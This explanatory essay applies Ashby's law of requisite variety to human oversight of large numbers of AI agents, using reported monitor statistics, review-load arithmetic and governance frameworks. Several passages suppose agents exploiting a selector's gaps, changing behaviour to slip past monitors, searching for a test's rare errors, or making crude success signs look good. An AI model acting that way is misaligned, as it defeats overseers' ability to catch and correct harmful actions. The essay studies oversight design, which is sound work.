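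Work can take a long time even when its requisite variety is low. The manager's requisite variety is two however many claims arrive, but more claims take longer to judge. Similarly, a remote with four buttons can send the robot anywhere in the flat, but someone still has to press a button every time a room needs cleaning.

More time can also make up for having too few responses. The author notes that the owner could signal a room with a series of button presses. With three buttons, two presses give nine combinations, more than enough for four rooms. The owner is then limited by how much he can signal in the time available, which Ashby measured as channel capacity.

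### Four possible futures

The author applies this to a team of people supervising an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The example is generous to the people. The AI reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem, and asks them for an answer whenever it is unsure. The author sees four ways this could go:

- The AI asks more and more questions until people can't keep up. They lose control even though the AI wants them to have it.
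- The AI asks more and more questions, but people enhance their own thinking and keep up.
- The AI system becomes more complex, but the number of important decisions it refers to people stays about the same.
- People need to supply only a fixed amount of information about what they want, and after that the AI needs no more answers.

In the last case, the amount could be small if the AI's concepts are close to people's own. It could also be about as large as a full description of a human brain, in which case the AI would have to consult simulated people on major decisions.

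The author concludes that people must think faster or surrender control, but this follows only if the number of decisions referred to them keeps growing. If that number stays constant, the system can grow without adding to anyone's workload. The author thinks we would have to be very lucky for that to happen, but doesn't estimate how quickly referrals would increase. Organisations deliberately achieve something similar by delegating. A company that grows from ten employees to 10,000 doesn't send its chief executive a thousand times as many decisions, because managers take most of them.

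### Reviewing 30,000 agents

Figures that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published in September 2026 make a rough calculation possible. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Suppose each agent makes one decision an hour that someone might want to review, and a reviewer can judge 60 decisions an hour. Both rates are assumptions, not Anthropic's figures. Reviewing everything would then take

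$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 1}{60} = 500 \text{ reviewers}$$

at work at any one time. If only 1% of the decisions need a person, 300 an hour remain and five reviewers are enough. Agents also work at night and at weekends. If each reviewer works 40 of the week's 168 hours, the company has to employ 2,100 people in the first case and 21 in the second.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If 30,000 agents made them over the month's 744 hours, each agent made about 45 an hour, though many were probably small steps that nobody would want to review individually.

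| Decisions per agent per hour | Share that needs a person | Reviewers at work at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | All | 500 |
| 1 (assumed) | 1% | 5 |
| 45 (from the August total) | All | 22,500 |
| 45 (from the August total) | 1% | 225 |

A model with ten times as many weights would need the same number of reviewers, unless it made more decisions or its decisions took longer to judge. A short script that asked for approval once a second would need 60 reviewers if each request took a minute to judge.

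In practice, Anthropic's staff see far fewer cases than one would expect from any of these figures. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every agent action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another monitor analyses activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. At a minute each, reading all 100,000 transcripts would take about 1,700 hours and reading the 50 would take less than an hour, although the cases that reach people probably need much more than a minute each.

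Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the second monitor flags one to two of every 1,000 records. If the weekly total counts the same kind of record, the monitor covers 50 to 100 million records a week, and people see one in every one to two million.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and relates this to Amdahl's law. Under that law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. If review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce software, even instant coding makes the whole job at most five times as fast.

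### Who picks the one per cent

Five reviewers can replace 500 only if something has already found the right 300 decisions out of 30,000. Whatever makes that selection becomes part of the oversight, and the reviewers can't correct its omissions because they never see them.

Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 decisions each hour are harmful, which is again an assumption. The table compares three ways of choosing what to send to people:

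| How the selector chooses | Decisions sent per hour | Reviewers needed | Harmful decisions missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at random | 300 | 5 | 29.7 on average |
| Flags 90% of harmful decisions and 10% of the others | 3,024 | 51 | 3 |
| Flags 90% of harmful decisions and 1% of the others | 327 | 6 | 3 |

Choosing decisions at random keeps the workload down but finds almost no harmful ones. The other two selectors differ only in how much of the reviewers' time they waste, and both miss 72 harmful decisions a day. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't reduce that number. The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they approve one in ten of the harmful decisions they see, another 65 a day get through.

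Finding out how many harmful decisions a selector misses takes a lot of review time. If three of nearly 30,000 unflagged decisions were harmful, a reviewer who read 300 of them at random would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one harmful decision. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 18,700, which would take about 310 hours.

The three measures of oversight that Infobae lists don't show what share of harmful actions a monitor misses. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitors examine, latency is the delay before they examine it, and the escalation rate is how often they pass a case on. A monitor that approved everything could have full coverage and almost no delay. To estimate the miss rate, a company has to test the monitor on actions already known to be harmful, or pay people to read what the monitor let through.

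The assumed 90% also applies only to accidents, not to an agent that can identify the selector's gaps and use them.

### Ashby's law in plans for governing agents

Ashby's law has become part of the case for new ways of supervising AI agents in companies. In *The CASE Framework*, three authors apply it to teams of people and agents, and conclude that human oversight without technical help "fails mathematically, not managerially". They give two inequalities. The first is

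$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A|O),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the agents' behaviour that requires regulation and $H(O)$ is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, and mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity. The inequality is therefore true of every overseer, including one who approves or rejects by tossing a coin. It can't show that any arrangement is inadequate.

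The second inequality carries the argument:

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}.$$

$G$ is the gain from tools that stretch human attention, such as automated sorting, summaries and rules that send only exceptions to people. The paper's condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. The condition makes good sense if $V$ counts decisions per hour. For example, if five reviewers can together judge 300 decisions an hour, they need a gain of 100 to oversee agents that make 30,000.

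The authors reason differently when they explain why people fall short. They argue that the agents' variety grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their freedom to act, while human variety is fixed. What grows combinatorially is the number of possible behaviours. If 30,000 agents each make one yes-or-no choice, there are 2 to the power of 30,000 possible combinations but only 30,000 choices to review. Doubling the number of agents squares the number of combinations but only doubles the reviewers' work.

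Interactions between agents could make the work grow faster than that. The paper points out that the number of interactions can rise with the square of the number of agents. For example, 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs. If one pair in a million caused a problem each hour that neither agent would have caused alone, people would have 450 more decisions to make every hour. With 60,000 agents, they would have 1,800. Most pairs may never affect each other, however, and more pairs mean more work for people only if they cause more problems that need an answer.

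The paper calls one practical consequence of this the zero-touch deployment paradox. A company that automates the release of new agents will soon have many more of them, and oversight will fall behind unless the gain $G$ also rises. This warning assumes only that the number of decisions grows with the number of agents.

The controls that the framework recommends do count decisions. Software handles routine cases, other AI systems investigate anomalies, and people decide what remains. Agents have to wait for approval only on actions with serious consequences. The framework also includes an error budget,

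$$B = (1 - \text{SLO}) \times N_{\text{decisions}},$$

where the SLO, or service-level objective, is the share of decisions that should be good. A target of 99.9% over 30,000 decisions allows 30 bad ones. As the agents use up the budget, the company gives them less freedom and sends more of their work to people. But this works only for bad decisions that someone detects. An undetected one leaves the budget looking healthy, and the agents keep their freedom.

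The framework defines the relevant quantity as behaviour that needs regulation, bases its argument on the larger number of possible behaviours, and then manages the number of decisions. It never relies on a count of internal states. The paper acknowledges that $H(A)$ is hard to estimate precisely in a working company.

They also coded 62 documented failures of AI agents, with language models doing the first reading, and found that 69% involved a weakness in human supervision. This category covers cases in which a person had the chance to step in but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority. The figure therefore doesn't show how often overseers had too much to judge.

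*The CASE Framework* also cites *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) for the argument that occasional audits alone have too little variety to oversee agents that choose their own course of action. Variety here means the number of possible courses of action, which are closer to disturbances than internal states are. But an audit needs to distinguish two courses of action only if they call for different findings.

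The main claim of *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* is that overseers can answer certain questions of fact from a log only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses and records the relation on which the answer depends. For example, a log might show that an agent made a payment at 14:02 but not whether anyone had authorised it. More reviewers couldn't settle that question from the log, because it doesn't contain the information. The paper presents adequate logs as necessary but not sufficient for good oversight.

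### Spending judgement on a better selector

Ashby's reply to the limit on human judgement was what he called amplification. A crane driver can't lift a locomotive, but he can move a lever that controls an engine that can. Energy is still conserved, because the extra power comes from the fuel. Ashby argued that the law of requisite variety likewise prevents people from directly magnifying their power to select, but lets them supplement it from other sources.

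In one of his examples, the voltage of an electricity supply fluctuates hundreds of times a second, too fast for anyone to correct by hand. The owner of the equipment looks in a catalogue that lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing one of the three takes only 1.6 bits of selection, but if he chooses the stabiliser, it will correct the voltage all year.

In another example, a water-bath needs 100 temperature corrections a day, each a choice between heating and cooling, which comes to 36,500 bits of selection a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets back about 36 times as much selection in a year as he put in.

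Ashby also imagined 20 men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They can't adjust every room by hand, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air-conditioners. Each machine detects the state of its own room, so that information never has to pass through the men. The men and machines together can therefore regulate more than the men could alone. Each man is still subject to Ashby's bound on intelligence, which says that nobody can select more than their capacity as a transducer allows.

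He thought the same could be done for intelligence. If solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many, then a person with a modest ability to select can use it to build or choose a machine with more. He argued that this already happens in nature, since genes specify a brain that learns from its surroundings and ends up regulating far better than the genes could have specified in detail. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, his paper from the same year, develops the idea by proposing that a machine could generate possible answers and keep one that meets conditions set by its designer.

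Amplification lets a few reviewers oversee far more decisions than they could judge themselves. Suppose they want to know whether a monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful decisions. They collect 300 decisions known to be harmful, and the monitor flags all of them. A monitor that missed 1% or more would flag all 300 less than 5% of the time. If judging each example takes a minute, five reviewers can finish the test in an hour. The monitor can then screen 30,000 decisions an hour, which would otherwise take 500 reviewers.

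The gain is real only if the 300 examples resemble the decisions the monitor will face. The stabiliser's owner has an easier task, because the electricity supply doesn't change its behaviour to get past the device. Agents might change theirs to get past a monitor, and the 300 examples would then show only that it catches what agents used to do. People also have to recognise harmful decisions well enough to collect the examples. If they can't, more time to choose a monitor won't by itself get them a better one.

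### Checking an answer and finding one

Overseers with limited ability can judge the most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Factoring is the standard example. To find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, someone who tries the primes in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83. Anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with one multiplication. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core to factor RSA-250, a 250-digit number, and an ordinary computer can check their answer in a fraction of a second. An overseer could therefore accept factors from an AI far better at mathematics than any person, because wrong factors would not multiply to the original number.

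Checking a group at once can also save effort. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly $10^{73}$ in the visible universe. Testing atoms one by one, even at a million a second, would take an impossibly long time. Someone who could ask each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would finish in just over four minutes.

Overseers can sometimes do the same. Suppose 30,000 agents are forbidden to spend money and one of them does. If the accounts show total spending for any group of agents, a reviewer can find it with 15 checks by halving the group each time, without reading any of the agents' decisions. This works only if the harm shows up in the total and the agents' effects can be separated. Ashby observed that regulation would be impossible in a world where everything affected everything else, so that turning a page might change the lights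 or the speed of the clock.

Many tests people would want to apply to an AI's work are less exact than multiplication. Suppose a test of computer programs wrongly passes one faulty program in a thousand. If a programmer submits a single faulty program, the test will almost certainly reject it. An AI that keeps generating different faulty programs until one passes has a 63% chance of getting one through within 1,000 attempts. The AI's ability to search through many answers makes it useful, but also makes it likely to find the test's rare errors.

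Some judgements are easy to confirm in only one direction. A reviewer can quickly verify a security flaw that someone points out, but can't confirm the absence of flaws as easily. Similarly, a monitor that flags a decision can attach its evidence, so people can check its alarms with much less effort than they would need to check that the decisions it didn't flag were safe.

Other results are hard to judge because they take too long to appear or depend on too many things. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom the LessWrong author quotes, expects that people supervising a very large AI operation would be unable to judge individual decisions, such as how many units a factory should make in a quarter. They would have to rely on crude signs, such as whether profits were rising. An AI that had learned to make these signs look good would pass that check even if its decisions were bad.

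Where there is no easy and exact check, the overseer's skill matters as well as the time available. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones in four games. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three.
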